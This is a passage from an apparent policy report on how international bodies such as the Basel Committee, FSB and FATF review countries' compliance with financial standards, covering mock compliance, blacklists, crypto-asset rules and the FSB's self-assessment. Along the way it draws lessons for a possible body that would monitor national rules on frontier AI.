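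The higher grades are still not a fair measure of effort, for several reasons. The most important is that countries' banks differ in size and business. Assessors weigh a deviation by its effect on banks' capital ratios. Suppose two countries both copy the EU's exemption of company derivatives from the CVA charge. In one, large banks hold huge portfolios of these contracts, and the exemption raises their ratios by half a percentage point. In the other, banks hold almost none, and their ratios barely move. The first country could receive a low grade for that component and the second a high one, even though their rules are the same. The method sensibly directs attention to deviations that could hurt the financial system, but it also makes it easier for a country with simple banks to get a good grade.

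The market-risk standard changes almost nothing in a country whose banks trade little, so such a country can easily adopt it by the deadline or ignore it for years. Argentina had taken no steps on it by October 2025.

Late starts are another complication, because by the time the assessors reached most of the newer members, they had published reports on several others, and regulators could read these to see what the assessors objected to. A country writing new rules could also follow the Basel text more closely than one amending regulations that its banks had spent 20 years adapting to. China looked slow in 2019 partly because it had further to go.

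Frontier AI would produce an extreme version of the problem with bank size. Countries with no frontier developer could adopt the strictest safety rules without burdening any company of their own, and they would rank highest if rules were graded without regard to whom they applied to.

### Mock compliance

A good grade may also hide weak enforcement. In *Governing Finance* (2008), a book on how East Asian countries adopted international standards after the 1997 crisis, Walter called formal adoption with weak enforcement "mock compliance".

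Under capital rules identical to the Basel text, the same bank can report very different capital ratios depending on how its supervisor treats bad loans. Suppose a bank has $10 million of capital and $100 million of risk-weighted assets, for a capital ratio of 10%. Borrowers have stopped repaying $20 million of its loans, and the bank could recover only half of that. A strict supervisor makes the bank record the $10 million loss, which wipes out its capital. A lenient one lets the bank extend the loans for another five years and keep treating them as sound, so it still reports a ratio of 10%, comfortably above the minimum.

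After 1997, governments in the region had strong reasons to adopt international standards. Indonesia, Korea and Thailand had borrowed from the IMF and promised reforms, and foreign investors had lost confidence. Reformers there and in Malaysia and Taiwan used the Basel standards against domestic opponents of tighter regulation. But the banks and companies that would have paid for strict enforcement still had allies in government. Walter argues that enforcement weakens where compliance is expensive for influential firms and hard for outsiders to check. Governments can then adopt the standards to satisfy foreign lenders and enforce them loosely to satisfy local companies.

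This evidence is a limited guide to the countries that became members in 2009. It predates the Basel Committee's grading programme, and it concerns governments under pressure from lenders, whereas the 2009 members volunteered. Several of the countries it covers have never joined either body. A country's record after a crisis also does not settle how it behaves 20 years later. Indonesia did join, and in 2019 an official from a rich country cited its financial regulation to Walter as a possible "island of excellence".

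But the Basel Committee's grades cannot rule out mock compliance, since they cover only the text of the rules. India's capital rules, for example, received the top grade in 2015 and were in some respects stricter than Basel. Over the next few years, bad loans mounted in the state-owned banks, which hold about 70% of the banking sector. The central bank restricted new lending at the weakest of them, and the government objected, partly because it wanted more credit for small firms. The central bank's governor, Urjit Patel, resigned in December 2018, three weeks after a widely reported meeting between the two sides.

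India's regulator was trying to enforce its rules and the government was resisting, so India is not a clear case of mock compliance. But the dispute was about what decides whether a capital rule works, and India's grade could not reflect it.

Rules stricter than the standard need the same scrutiny. In slides for a conference at the London School of Economics, Walter noted that after Basel III more countries announced requirements above the minimum, including the United States, Sweden, China and India. He raised the possibility of "mock" over-compliance, in which a government sets a high headline requirement but offsets it with leniency elsewhere. High requirements can also have an honest purpose. Mongolian regulators saw them as a way to compensate for weak governance, because a supervisor who doubts the banks' figures may want a larger margin for error.

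Adoption on paper seems to be common outside the Basel Committee. Jones and Zeitz found that most non-members had adopted Basel II and III in a "shallow and highly selective" way. By this they mainly mean that countries pick the simpler parts. That is often sensible for a poor country with simple banks, but it becomes a problem when the country tells investors it has adopted Basel III.

This gives governments an incentive to adopt standards without applying them. An official table shows a gap for a government that openly refuses a standard, which the FSB, newspapers and others can then criticise, as they do the United States, but it shows no gap for a government that adopts the standard and doesn't apply it. The IMF's assessments of bank supervision reduce this problem. In AI, few people outside a developer and its home government could tell whether officials were really checking the developer's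 safety tests, so passing a law would be even weaker evidence that a government was applying it.

### Russia's frozen record

Russia joined both bodies in 2009 and was a fairly ordinary member for about ten years. The Basel Committee published its assessment of Russia's capital rules in March 2016, and the Russian central bank replied that the exercise had been a valuable chance to refine its regulations. Its officials were sometimes more critical in private than those of other members, but they saw practical uses for the standards even after Western countries imposed financial sanctions in 2014. The governor, Elvira Nabiullina, argued in 2018 that sanctions were no reason for Russian banks to be less stable.

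Russia has not updated its entry in the Basel Committee's record of which rules members have adopted since the end of September 2021. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the BIS, which hosts the Committee, suspended the Russian central bank from all its meetings and services. The Committee's timetable of assessments up to 2030 does not include Russia. The Committee states that it has reviewed all members' rules on stable funding and large exposures, but it lists no such review for Russia.

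The official record therefore does not show whether Russia complies. Its central bank may have applied the rest of Basel III, which its officials had good domestic reasons to do, or it may have relaxed its rules to help banks survive the sanctions. For this reason, the comparison of older and newer members above leaves Russia out, which could raise or lower the newer members' average.

The Russian case also shows that a country's peer review record ends when its government stops taking part, because reviewers have no access of their own. Financial regulators lost information about Russian banks when those banks were under their greatest strain. The loss was bearable because sanctions had already cut many of the banks' links with the rest of the world. If relations between the United States and China broke down, an AI body could lose its information about one of them when other members most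 needed it, and that country's models would still be in use everywhere.

Neither the FSB nor the Basel Committee has expelled Russia. The FSB's membership list of June 2025 still includes Russia's finance ministry and central bank, and the Basel Committee still counts Russia among its 28 jurisdictions. The FSB's website lists a Russian deputy finance minister as co-chair of its regional group for the Commonwealth of Independent States, whose tasks include promoting international standards among Russia's neighbours.

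## Lists of uncooperative countries: what happens when a review carries a cost

The FSB's country reviews and the Basel Committee's grades carry no penalty, and Switzerland, the EU and the United States have all left criticised rules in place for years. From 2011 to 2014, the FSB also published lists meant to make banks wary of the countries on them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, has published such lists since 2000.

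### The FSB's list

In April 2009 the G20's leaders asked the FSB for ways to make countries follow financial standards, including countries outside the FSB. The FSB began in March 2010 by looking only at whether a country's regulators can and do share information with foreign regulators. This choice made sense because, when Lehman failed, British regulators had depended on a parent company they could not supervise.

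The Financial Stability Board (FSB) ranked more than 200 territories by financial importance, using measures such as market size and cross-border investment, and picked about 60 to review, including all 24 of its member countries and territories. According to its *Global adherence to regulatory and supervisory standards on international cooperation* (2011), the FSB did no inspections of its own. It used the latest IMF and World Bank assessment of each country's supervision, looking at 14 principles on matters such as licensing and the sharing of confidential data. A country passed if it was compliant or largely compliant with all of the relevant standards, or all but one. Countries that fell short entered a confidential dialogue with specialists from FSB members. The IMF and the World Bank took no part in deciding which countries to list, because their own rules forbid it.

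On 2 November 2011 the FSB published the results for 61 jurisdictions. Of these, 41 had passed, 18 were working on their weaknesses, and two, Libya and Venezuela, were named as non-cooperative. The IMF and the World Bank had never assessed either country, and neither had held talks with the FSB. The FSB attributed Libya's failure to engage to the Gaddafi government, which had just fallen, and later suspended the country from the process.

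The FSB could also have named countries for making too little progress or for withholding their assessments, but those categories were empty in both 2011 and 2014. Russia had weaknesses in banking, insurance and securities supervision in 2011 and still had weaknesses in all three in December 2014, but it stayed off the list because it was talking to the FSB. Argentina, Indonesia and Türkiye, also FSB members, had not passed the review by then either.

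The penalty was mild too. In June 2014, more than three years after it first judged Venezuela non-cooperative, the FSB advised financial institutions to exercise "appropriate caution" in doing business there. Each member could decide for itself whether to go further, for instance by examining banks with Venezuelan links more closely. Venezuela had still not replied by the end of the year.

The Financial Stability Board's *Global adherence to regulatory and supervisory standards on international cooperation* (2014) put 46 jurisdictions in the top group, 13 in the middle and only Venezuela at the bottom. The FSB also announced that six more jurisdictions, including Nigeria and Qatar, would join the exercise in 2015. No update followed, and the FSB's web page for its *Initiative on Cooperation and Information Exchange* still gives the December 2014 figures as the latest.

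Five countries moved up to the top group in those three years: China, the Czech Republic, India, Poland and Saudi Arabia. Some of this progress came from being assessed for the first time. China had never had an assessment, and India and Saudi Arabia had never had one for insurance. Publishing the list probably contributed little, because the FSB reported in April 2011, before it published any names, that all but a few of the jurisdictions it had contacted either met the standards or were already reforming.

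### How FATF lists a country

The G7 set up FATF in 1989. FATF and nine regional bodies modelled on it evaluate countries against its 40 recommendations in peer reviews called mutual evaluations. A team of about five legal, financial and law enforcement experts studies the country's laws and then spends around ten working days there. It rates how well the laws meet each recommendation, on a four-step scale much like the Basel Committee's, and gives 11 further ratings for how well the system works in practice. A plenary meeting adopts the report at least 27 weeks after the visit, and the government can argue for changes before and during that meeting.

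A country with poor ratings usually has a year to fix its main problems. If it doesn't, FATF draws up an action plan with the government. The country goes on the grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", if the government commits to the plan, and on the blacklist if it refuses. FATF can also blacklist a country that makes too little progress on its plan. In February 2021 the grey list had 19 countries and the blacklist had two, Iran and North Korea.

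Dialogue was enough to keep Russia off the FSB's list, but FATF can put a government on its grey list even if it cooperates fully, and the government must then make changes to get off it.

### Why banks react

FATF asks its members to take countermeasures against countries on the blacklist, but the grey list doesn't restrict transactions. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) explain in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, that many banks load FATF's lists into their payment-screening software. When FATF adds a country to a list, payments that used to go through automatically may have to wait for staff to check them.

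Suppose a New York bank earns $40,000 a year by handling dollar payments for a small bank in a country that FATF has just grey-listed. The extra checks cost it $60,000 a year, so it ends the relationship. The small bank must then find another, probably more expensive, route for its customers' money, although no regulator has ordered anything and the customers have done nothing wrong. Investors who know little about the country may also put their money elsewhere because of the listing. The World Bank and commercial institutions often class a listed country as high-risk and slow or stop payments to it, according to Just Security.

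### What a listing costs

The best-known estimate comes from an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), which found that capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP when FATF grey-listed a country (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 10.5%). Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by around 3% of GDP.

These are percentages of quarterly GDP. A country with an annual output of $100 billion produces about $25 billion in a quarter, so the estimate implies that it receives about $1.9 billion less per quarter around the time of the listing, not that it loses $7.6 billion a year.

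Countries are listed for reasons that may also put off investors, so the effect of the listing itself is hard to isolate. Kida and Paetzold began with 2,842 variables that might matter, including exchange rates, growth forecasts, credit ratings and American interest rates. They used lasso, a form of regression that drops variables that add little to its predictions. They ran it once to find what predicts capital inflows and once to find what predicts a listing. They then estimated the effect of listing in an ordinary regression that held both sets of variables constant.

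The result held up in several checks, but it rests on few cases. Only 28 of the 81 countries in the main sample had ever been on the list, and quarters around a listing made up about 0.7% of the data. The estimate drops to 4.8% if one counts only the quarters next to the listing instead of three on either side. The main estimate is also suspiciously large, since only about one in four emerging and developing countries had a bigger quarterly fall in inflows during the global financial crisis.

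Greece shows how the method could go wrong. FATF listed it in February 2010, three months before the EU and the IMF lent it money to prevent a default. Investors were leaving for reasons unrelated to money laundering. The study's domestic variables, including credit ratings, are lagged by a year, so they would describe Greece before its debt crisis.

Lagarda and Verastegui find a much smaller effect in data on 86 countries up to 2024. Bank and capital inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter in the example above. Over a year, the loss comes to 0.6–0.8% of GDP. The study also compared flows just before and just after FATF published each listing, and found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This is good evidence that the listing itself matters, since a gradual economic decline would not be expected to cause a drop timed to FATF's publication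 dates. After countries left the list, they recovered only 40–70% of the loss.

Other results vary widely. In earlier studies that Kida and Paetzold review, Robert Kudrle found little systematic effect on 38 tax havens, while Julia Morse found that bank inflows fell by 15–16%.

The smaller recent estimate is more believable, and it is still a serious loss for a poor country. But a finance minister who has heard the 7.6% figure may act on it even if it is wrong, so the threat of being listed can influence a government more than the actual loss would.

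### Who ends up on the list

The most common complaint about FATF is that its lists fall mostly on poorer countries. *Do Things Fall Apart?* (2024), a book chapter on what listing means for developing countries, attributes this to implicit bias. Afronomicslaw (2024), which publishes on international economic law and Africa, points out that FATF has never listed Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg or Japan, all of which Afronomicslaw counts among the top suppliers of financial secrecy. It adds that Canada avoided criticism despite years of findings about money laundering in British Columbia.

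Part of the pattern has a less sinister explanation. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) find that how well countries comply depends mainly on their wealth and size, probably because much of the cost is fixed. A country of two million people needs a financial intelligence unit and trained prosecutors just as a country of 60 million does. *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing*, from the British security think tank RUSI, makes a similar point about governments that also have to pay for food, health care and basic security. Even unbiased assessors would therefore list more poor countries than rich ones.

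This answers the charge of bias better than the charge of unfairness. FATF's ratings measure how good a country's defences are, not how much dirty money passes through it. A rich financial centre with decent laws can handle far more dirty money than a poor country with bad ones, yet the poor country is the one that faces the penalty.

FATF's treatment of powerful states is harder to defend. Kida and Paetzold list more than 70 countries and territories that FATF grey-listed between 2000 and 2017. Neither China nor any of the 15 countries that founded FATF is among them, and no founding member has been listed since. But G20 membership does not protect a country from listing, since Argentina, Indonesia, Russia and Türkiye were all on the list at some point. FATF has therefore been tougher on some FSB members than the FSB was.

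Countries can also learn to pass a review without changing much in practice. In the early 2000s FATF mainly checked whether the right laws existed, and some countries got off the list by passing laws, then went back on because they did not apply them. FATF responded by also rating effectiveness, under methods it adopted in 2012–13, and it gives effectiveness still more weight in the round of evaluations that began in late 2025. Of the 19 countries on the grey list in February 2021, 11 had been on it before and had left. Some of the 11 may have returned because the test became harder, not because they had slipped. The studies of capital flows do not show that listing reduces money laundering either, as Lagarda and Verastegui acknowledge.

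Governments can also use the pressure for their own ends. RUSI's *Financial Crime Country Lists in a Fragmenting World Order* reports that Pakistan's opposition accused Imran Khan's government of using FATF as an excuse for draconian laws against it.

### What a penalty adds

Venezuela was on both lists. FATF grey-listed it in October 2010 and removed it in February 2013, which suggests that the government did enough of what FATF asked. Over the same period, the Venezuelan authorities did not enter dialogue with the FSB. The obvious explanation is that FATF's listing threatened the country's access to foreign banks, while the FSB's did not come with a warning to those banks until 2014. But this is only one country, and FATF also offered a definite plan and way off the list.

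The contrast with unpenalised reviews suggests that a penalty can get a reluctant government to cooperate and pass laws, most easily where, as RUSI puts it, "political will exists". It is less clear that a penalty changes what officials and banks do afterwards. A penalty also gives a government more reason to dispute its ratings, which FATF's procedure allows it to do at length.

This evidence does not show that the same pressure would have moved Switzerland on fines or the United States on Basel III. The New York bank in the example can drop a client in a small country with little effect on its business. But a foreign bank that dropped its American counterparts would lose much of its access to dollar payments, so it would ignore a list that named the United States. Kida and Paetzold left China out of their sample, partly because of its size, and Lagarda and Verastegui found that bank inflows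 fell less than half as much in advanced economies as in emerging ones.

A list might help an AI monitoring body put pressure on a small country that offered lax rules to attract developers, if chip suppliers, cloud companies and customers took the listing seriously. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, could make a listing do more harm to other countries than to themselves. They could also leave the body, as members of the FSB are free to do.

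## Crypto-assets: peer review of a fast-moving technology

When the Basel Committee and FATF assessed countries, nearly all of them already had bank supervisors and criminal laws. In 2025 the FSB reviewed rules for crypto-assets, which are digital tokens such as bitcoin that people hold and transfer on shared electronic ledgers instead of through a bank. Some members had no such rules, and others had not settled which agency should write them. Crypto-assets are the closest parallel to frontier AI among the subjects the FSB has reviewed, because both technologies are new, companies can choose which country to operate from, and regulators are often unsure what powers they have.

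The market also grew quickly while governments were drafting rules. The FSB (2025) put the value of all crypto-assets at about $4 trillion in early August 2025, almost double the figure a year earlier. Stablecoins made up just under $290 billion of that and had grown by almost three quarters. The reviewers thought the risks to the financial system were still limited, but they saw banks and investors becoming more exposed.

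### What the FSB asked for

The FSB started with stablecoins. Its *Regulation, supervision and oversight of “global stablecoin” arrangements* (2020) made ten recommendations and left governments room to fit them into their own law. A wider framework followed in July 2023, according to the FSB's *Crypto-assets and Global Stablecoins*. It has one set of recommendations for crypto-asset markets and firms, and a revised set for global stablecoins, which are stablecoins that people use in several jurisdictions and that could become important to the financial system of at least one of them.

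The framework follows the principle of "same activity, same risk, same regulation". A crypto exchange that lends customers money to trade with should face rules like those for a stockbroker that does the same. Authorities should have the powers and staff to license and supervise crypto firms, see their data wherever the firms keep it, and work with foreign authorities. Stablecoin issuers should hold a capital buffer, let holders exchange their tokens for money, and have a plan for winding themselves up.

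An assessor can measure little of this. Two competent assessors might disagree, for example, about whether a country's regulation is "comprehensive". By contrast, anyone can look up whether a country's rules include the Basel Committee's 1,250% risk weight for banks' own holdings of bitcoin and other unbacked crypto-assets. At the 8% minimum capital ratio, that weight requires a bank to have as much capital as the whole holding is worth.

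### How the reviewers worked

Arthur Yuen, who had led the second review of Switzerland, chaired the team. Its members came from authorities in eight countries, the European Central Bank, the IMF and the World Bank. They relied mainly on a questionnaire. According to the FSB's *Progress towards implementing comprehensive regulatory frameworks for crypto-asset activities* (2025), the team covered 37 jurisdictions, including the FSB's 24 member countries and territories and 13 non-members such as Bermuda, Nigeria and the Philippines. The team also held two roundtables and received ten written comments from the public.

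The United States did not answer the questionnaire because Congress was passing a stablecoin law at the time. The reviewers used public documents instead, although two of them worked for American authorities.

They placed each jurisdiction at one of five stages, as of August 2025:

| Stage | Crypto-assets | Stablecoins |
|---|---|---|
| No framework in place | 6 | 11 |
| Partial regulations in place | 3 | 3 |
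| Plans under public discussion | 4 | 6 |
| Framework proposed but not final | 4 | 4 |
| Framework finalised | 11 | 5 |
| Total | 28 | 29 |

The total falls from 37 to 28 because the eight EU countries count as one and the crypto-asset column has no entry for the United States or Russia. The stablecoin column includes the United States, but the five finished frameworks in that column are those of the EU, Hong Kong, Japan, Bermuda and the Bahamas.

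Five of the ten non-members in the table had finished their crypto-asset rules, compared with six of the 18 members. The sample makes non-members look better than they are as a group, since those in it had volunteered, but it is another sign that helping to write a standard does not make a government quicker to adopt it.

The stages measure progress in making rules, not the quality of the rules. "Finalised" means that the rules are complete and public, even if they have not taken effect or depart from the recommendations. The EU is at the top stage although its law leaves out the lending and borrowing of crypto-assets, which the FSB regards as a gap. Such lending lets customers bet more than they can afford, so a fall in prices can force many of them to sell at once. Only Bermuda and the Bahamas regulate this lending comprehensively. China is at the lowest stage, along with Lebanon, because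 the reviewers counted its complete ban as having no framework.

### What members forecast and what reviewers found

The FSB had also surveyed authorities in 2024 and 2025 about when they expected to be in line with the recommendations. In 2025, 62% of FSB members expected to be in line on crypto-assets by the end of that year, and 50% on stablecoins. Most had kept the date they gave in 2024. The table compares these forecasts with the reviewers' findings for FSB members. The last column counts the FSB's five EU countries separately, as the survey appears to have done.

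| | Expected alignment by end of 2025 | Rules final in August 2025 | Same, with EU countries separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto-assets | 62% | 6 of 18 (33%) | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| Stablecoins | 50% | 3 of 19 (16%) | 7 of 23 (30%) |

The FSB warns against comparing the survey directly with the review, because they covered different jurisdictions (71 in the survey) and nobody rigorously checked the survey answers. The lack of checking mattered most where a country had only anti-money-laundering rules, which it could report as crypto regulation even though they do not address financial stability. Every FSB member that gave a substantive answer reported having some crypto-asset rules, but three of them, India, Mexico and Saudi Arabia, were at the lowest stage in the review.

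The two exercises also measured different things. The survey asked about alignment with the recommendations and counted from the date the rules take effect, whereas the reviewers asked only whether rules were final, which is an easier test to pass. However, the forecasts ran to December, which gave members four more months. A few may have finished by then, but it seems unlikely that enough did to close the gap, so members were probably too optimistic.

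One reason may be that, as with Basel III, the officials who answer surveys can promise to have a draft ready but don't control how parliaments vote. The FSB suggests this is why about a fifth to a quarter of members gave no date. In the same survey, 70% of members expected to be in line with both sets of recommendations by the end of 2026, which is the end of this month.

### A stablecoin issuer in El Salvador

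The reviewers were most critical of cooperation between countries, which they called "fragmented, inconsistent, and insufficient". Most authorities rely on an agreement among securities regulators, run by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). They use it mainly to investigate suspected offences, and in practice it does not cover risks to the financial system. In some countries the central bank regulates crypto firms and is outside the agreement. Definitions of a crypto-asset differ from country to country, and secrecy laws can stop a regulator from sharing information. No EU country in the review had yet signed a cooperation agreement with a foreign authority under the EU's crypto law.

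Tether, the company behind the largest stablecoin, is based in El Salvador, which does not belong to the FSB and was not among the 37 jurisdictions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Emerging Market Stablecoin Growth Is Creating Risks to Global Financial Stability*, published in November 2026, puts the market share of Tether's token, USDT, at 61%. About 27% of USDT's reserves are riskier assets such as bitcoin, gold and secured loans. EU rules allow exchanges to list only stablecoins with safe, liquid reserves, and American law will require approved liquid assets from January 2027.

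The Council estimates that emerging and developing economies accounted for at least 70% of the increase in USDT, Tether's stablecoin, since 2022. In Brazil, USDT has accounted for an average of 86% of trading between stablecoins and ordinary money. If a shopkeeper in São Paulo keeps her savings in USDT, Brazil's central bank can ask local exchanges to report her transactions, but it has no authority over Tether's reserves. Brazil was still drafting its stablecoin rules at the time of the review.

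On 29 October 2026 hackers stole $6.4 billion from Binance, the largest crypto exchange, and customers withdrew $5.3 billion in two days. The Council considers what would happen if thieves took the same amount from Tether. Tether has about $8 billion more in assets than it owes, so the theft would use up 80% of that surplus. Its assets would still cover its debts, but holders might doubt this and rush to redeem their tokens. Tether would then have to sell some of its $123 billion of US Treasury securities. The Council's worst case, in which it sells all of them, is extreme, but even a partial sale would spread the trouble to American markets. Neither American nor Brazilian authorities supervise Tether.

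The crypto firms told the reviewers in written comments that national rules strongly influence where they locate. Some also said that strict local rules make stablecoins harder to run, because each country that requires issuers to hold reserves locally splits up money they could otherwise use to pay any customer.

### A year later

The Plenary discussed the review in November 2025, and the FSB reported that members had emphasised the need for jurisdictions to align their rules. Most of those present came from jurisdictions that had not yet finished writing theirs.

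The FSB returned to stablecoins on 12 October 2026 with a note to the G20. Its main concern, as summarised in *Kiffmeister's #Fintech Daily Digest (20261012)* (Kiffmeister, 2026), is that stablecoins move across borders at any hour while their reserves sit in particular countries under particular laws. Suppose an issuer has sold 100 million one-dollar tokens, 40 million through a company in the EU and 60 million through one abroad, and each company keeps matching reserves. The tokens are identical, so in a panic holders redeem them wherever they expect to be paid fastest. If holders bring 70 million tokens to the EU company, it needs $30 million from abroad, and the foreign regulator may block the transfer to protect its own residents.

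The note also described how little information authorities have. Authorities depend on private data companies whose methods are opaque, and the ledgers do not identify who owns a token or where the owner lives. The FSB had found in 2025 that authorities in France, Singapore and the UK, among others, had doubts about the data they bought.

Bailey warned that arrangements for a stablecoin crisis are untested and that cross-border cooperation is in its infancy (Iqbal, 2026, *FSB stablecoin warning lands days before G20 meeting*). Yuen's team had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. The FSB proposed better monitoring and more support for members in carrying out the 2023 recommendations (Basar, 2026, *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*).

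Members had made some progress by then. The United States passed its stablecoin law, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025, but *Stablecoins After GENIUS* (Liang and Neiman, 2026) describes regulators as still finalising the rules under it in August 2026. Under the reviewers' definitions, the United States would still have been at the fourth stage, "proposed but not final", where they had put it a year before.

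Türkiye's record is less encouraging. In 2025 it was at the top stage for crypto-assets and the bottom one for stablecoins. According to the FSB's *Crypto Assets* page, a country review in November 2026 recommended that Türkiye set up a regime for stablecoins, put its monitoring of financial stability into operation, and strengthen supervision and enforcement. Türkiye therefore still lacked stablecoin rules, and its finished crypto-asset framework still needed work to be effective.

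### What reviewers can do with principles

The FSB published the review 27 months after the recommendations, which is quick for this field. The Basel Committee will grade most members' versions of its 2017 package more than ten years after agreeing it. The crypto reviewers also found things that were not visible in members' own reports, and they named the jurisdictions concerned. They noted that France and the Netherlands had licensed 18 crypto firms between them without requiring the reports needed to monitor financial stability. A finance ministry writing a crypto law could use the review as a checklist.

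But the review gave governments little reason to act on the list. None of its eight recommendations has a deadline, and one is for jurisdictions to assess their cross-border crypto activity "at the appropriate time". A member at the bottom stage receives no grade or penalty, and can point out that the stages were never meant as a judgement of its compliance.

Principles help reviewers spot a missing rule, as with lending in the EU, but are much less useful for judging a rule that exists. For example, under the recommendations, authorities should have timely access to firms' data. The reviewers singled out both Bermuda and Türkiye for frequent, standardised reporting, though Türkiye collects reports on financial risks every week and Bermuda collects them once a year from most firms. If both are acceptable, the principle seems to rule out almost no reporting schedule.

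Regulators still had good reasons to start with principles. Nobody knew in 2023 which kinds of crypto firm would matter most, and a detailed standard could have set the wrong numbers, as the liquidity ratio did for deposits that customers can withdraw at any time. Governments with very different laws could also agree on principles quickly. A body for frontier AI would face the same choice and would probably start with principles too.

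It could still write a few requirements that an outsider can check. For stablecoins, it might require issuers to publish their reserves every month and redeem tokens within a fixed number of days. Both are simple enough that a table could show which countries have adopted them, and several jurisdictions already require the first. These requirements would not make a stablecoin safe, and an issuer in El Salvador could ignore them. But a government that had not adopted them could no longer describe its rules as broadly in line with the standard.

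## The Financial Stability Board's verdict on its own monitoring, 2025 and 2026

Financial Stability Board (FSB) members were too optimistic about their own crypto rules, and by 2025 the G20 had doubts about their commitment to the other reforms agreed since 2008. South Africa, which held the G20 presidency that year, asked the FSB to review its 15 years of work getting members to carry out those reforms and monitoring whether they did.

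The FSB chose its former chair Randal Quarles to lead the review from outside, with four members of the Plenary: Ayman Al-Sayari, who governs Saudi Arabia's central bank; Mark Branson, who now heads the German regulator BaFin; Pablo Hernández de Cos, the general manager of the BIS; and Ryozo Himino of the Bank of Japan, who chairs the committee that runs the FSB's peer reviews. Himino was therefore in charge of much of the monitoring under review, and Quarles had chaired the FSB for part of the period. But the group knew where the weak points were, and its interim report of October 2025 is fairly blunt.

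Quarles's group compiled what the FSB and other bodies had already published about each reform and did no new checking. It left explaining the gaps to a later report.

### What members carried out

Outside Basel III, the FSB's interim report describes a record that varies a good deal from one kind of reform to another:

| Reform | Progress |
|---|---|
| Derivatives that firms trade directly with each other | Largely complete; the remaining gaps are in places with little trading |
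| Debt that global banks must issue to absorb losses if they fail | Required in every home or key host of a global bank except Brazil |
| Legal powers to wind up failing banks | Progress mostly in a few large centres, such as the EU, the UK and the US |
| Bankers' pay | Banks ahead of insurers and asset managers |
| Money market funds (2012) | Rules on managing liquidity in force in all but five jurisdictions |
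| Securitisation (2012) | Rules giving sellers a reason to care about loan quality in force in all but six |
| Data on short-term lending against securities (2015) | One jurisdiction complies fully, 14 in part and nine not at all |

The derivatives reforms did best. Before 2008, two firms that traded a derivative usually depended on each other to pay. Under the reforms, a central counterparty stands between the firms in many contracts, so each deals only with it. If one firm fails, the central counterparty can pay the other from the collateral the failed firm posted. Much risk is now concentrated in a few central counterparties, 14 of which matter to the financial systems of more than one jurisdiction.

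A central counterparty could fail too, and the FSB's resolution standard covers that case. But Quarles's group found no reassuring evidence that members had applied the standard to central counterparties. The reform that members implemented most fully therefore moved risk into central counterparties, and the FSB knows little about how ready members are for one to fail.

Progress was patchier in nonbank finance, which made up 49.1% of the world's financial assets in 2023. The FSB publishes a list of global systemically important banks every year, but it has no such list for nonbanks. It first published a list of insurers in 2013, suspended it in 2020 and dropped it in 2022, relying instead on a monitoring exercise run by insurance supervisors. In 2014 and 2015 it consulted on a method for identifying other systemically important nonbanks, but did not pursue it.

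Good compliance wasn't enough for money market funds. Securities regulators agreed on new recommendations in 2012, after the run on these funds, and by 2020 the rules in nine jurisdictions with about 95% of the funds' assets worldwide were generally in line with them. The funds were still prone to sudden withdrawals, partly because of the rules themselves. Suppose a fund may charge investors for withdrawing once its most liquid assets fall below 30% of the total. Investors who see the figure drop to 32% have a good reason to withdraw that day, which can start the kind of run the threshold was meant to stop. The FSB has since revised its recommendations.

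The worst result in the table concerns deals such as repos, in which a fund borrows cash against securities. A fund might borrow $98 against a bond worth $100, using only $2 of its own money. If lenders become nervous and will lend only $95 against the same bond, the fund has to sell the bond or find another $3, which is more than it originally put in. When many funds sell at once, bond prices fall and lenders become even more nervous.

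In 2015 the FSB recommended that members collect detailed data on this lending and set minimum margins on some of it. Ten years later, only one jurisdiction fully complied with the data recommendations. Members cited missing data, inadequate computer systems and confidentiality laws. On the other recommendations, some said the cost was too high for the size of their market, and others objected that competitors had delayed the minimum margins for years. The FSB had also moved its deadline for the margins because part of the work depended on the last part of Basel III.

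### Why the early reforms did best

Recommendations that members agreed soon after the crisis have the highest implementation rates. In his foreword, Quarles described "a concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation in recent years", which he wanted the G20 to address before it became entrenched.

The interim report suggests that the pattern arose because governments act while the crisis is fresh in their minds and because the pandemic diverted regulators to other work. Members have also had longer to carry out the older reforms. That must explain some of the pattern, but the recommendations on money market funds are only three years older than those on repo data, and the difference between their results is large.

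Switzerland's experience fits the first explanation. Quarles's group noted that the Swiss had taken significant steps to reform their regime since Credit Suisse failed, and called it "far from ideal that jurisdictions must experience a major crisis to drive reform".

The slowdown came even though the FSB was monitoring its members the whole time, which suggests that publishing progress reports is not enough to make governments act. The reports may still have helped, since members might have done even less without them. But the FSB published them both when members were acting quickly and when they were not, so something else probably explains the change in pace.

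### Members reporting on themselves

The FSB gets much of its information about its members from the members themselves. It sets the international standard for winding up failing financial firms, called the Key Attributes, which has 12 parts. Since 2012 it has published a yearly progress report based on members' own assessments. For banks, those assessments left out seven of the 12 parts, including the one on how to fund the winding up of a failing firm.

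The FSB had the means to check more thoroughly. With the IMF, the World Bank and others, it finished a method for assessing compliance in banking in 2016 and another for insurance in 2020, but by October 2025 no one had used either. Peer reviews in 2016 and 2019 covered only some of the standard and did not make clear which jurisdictions met all of it. The Basel Committee, by comparison, began its grading programme two years after agreeing the first part of Basel III. An AI body would do well to copy the Committee and set a date for the first independent assessments when governments agree the standard, while they are still keen.

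The FSB also uses a questionnaire to ask how easily the authorities could wind up each global bank. The bank's home authority fills it in, so the amount of detail varies between banks and from year to year. The FSB doesn't publish the results.

The record on hedge funds shows how little a member's own report can reveal. One recommendation was for supervisors to make banks manage the risk of dealing with hedge funds, for instance by monitoring how much the funds borrow and limiting the exposure to any one of them. By 2018 every member had reported implementing this fully. Credit Suisse still failed to manage this kind of risk with Archegos, which collapsed in 2021. Archegos managed one family's money and was not strictly a hedge fund, but it traded like one. Switzerland's report may well have been truthful, since a bank can fail to meet a requirement that is in its supervisor's rules.

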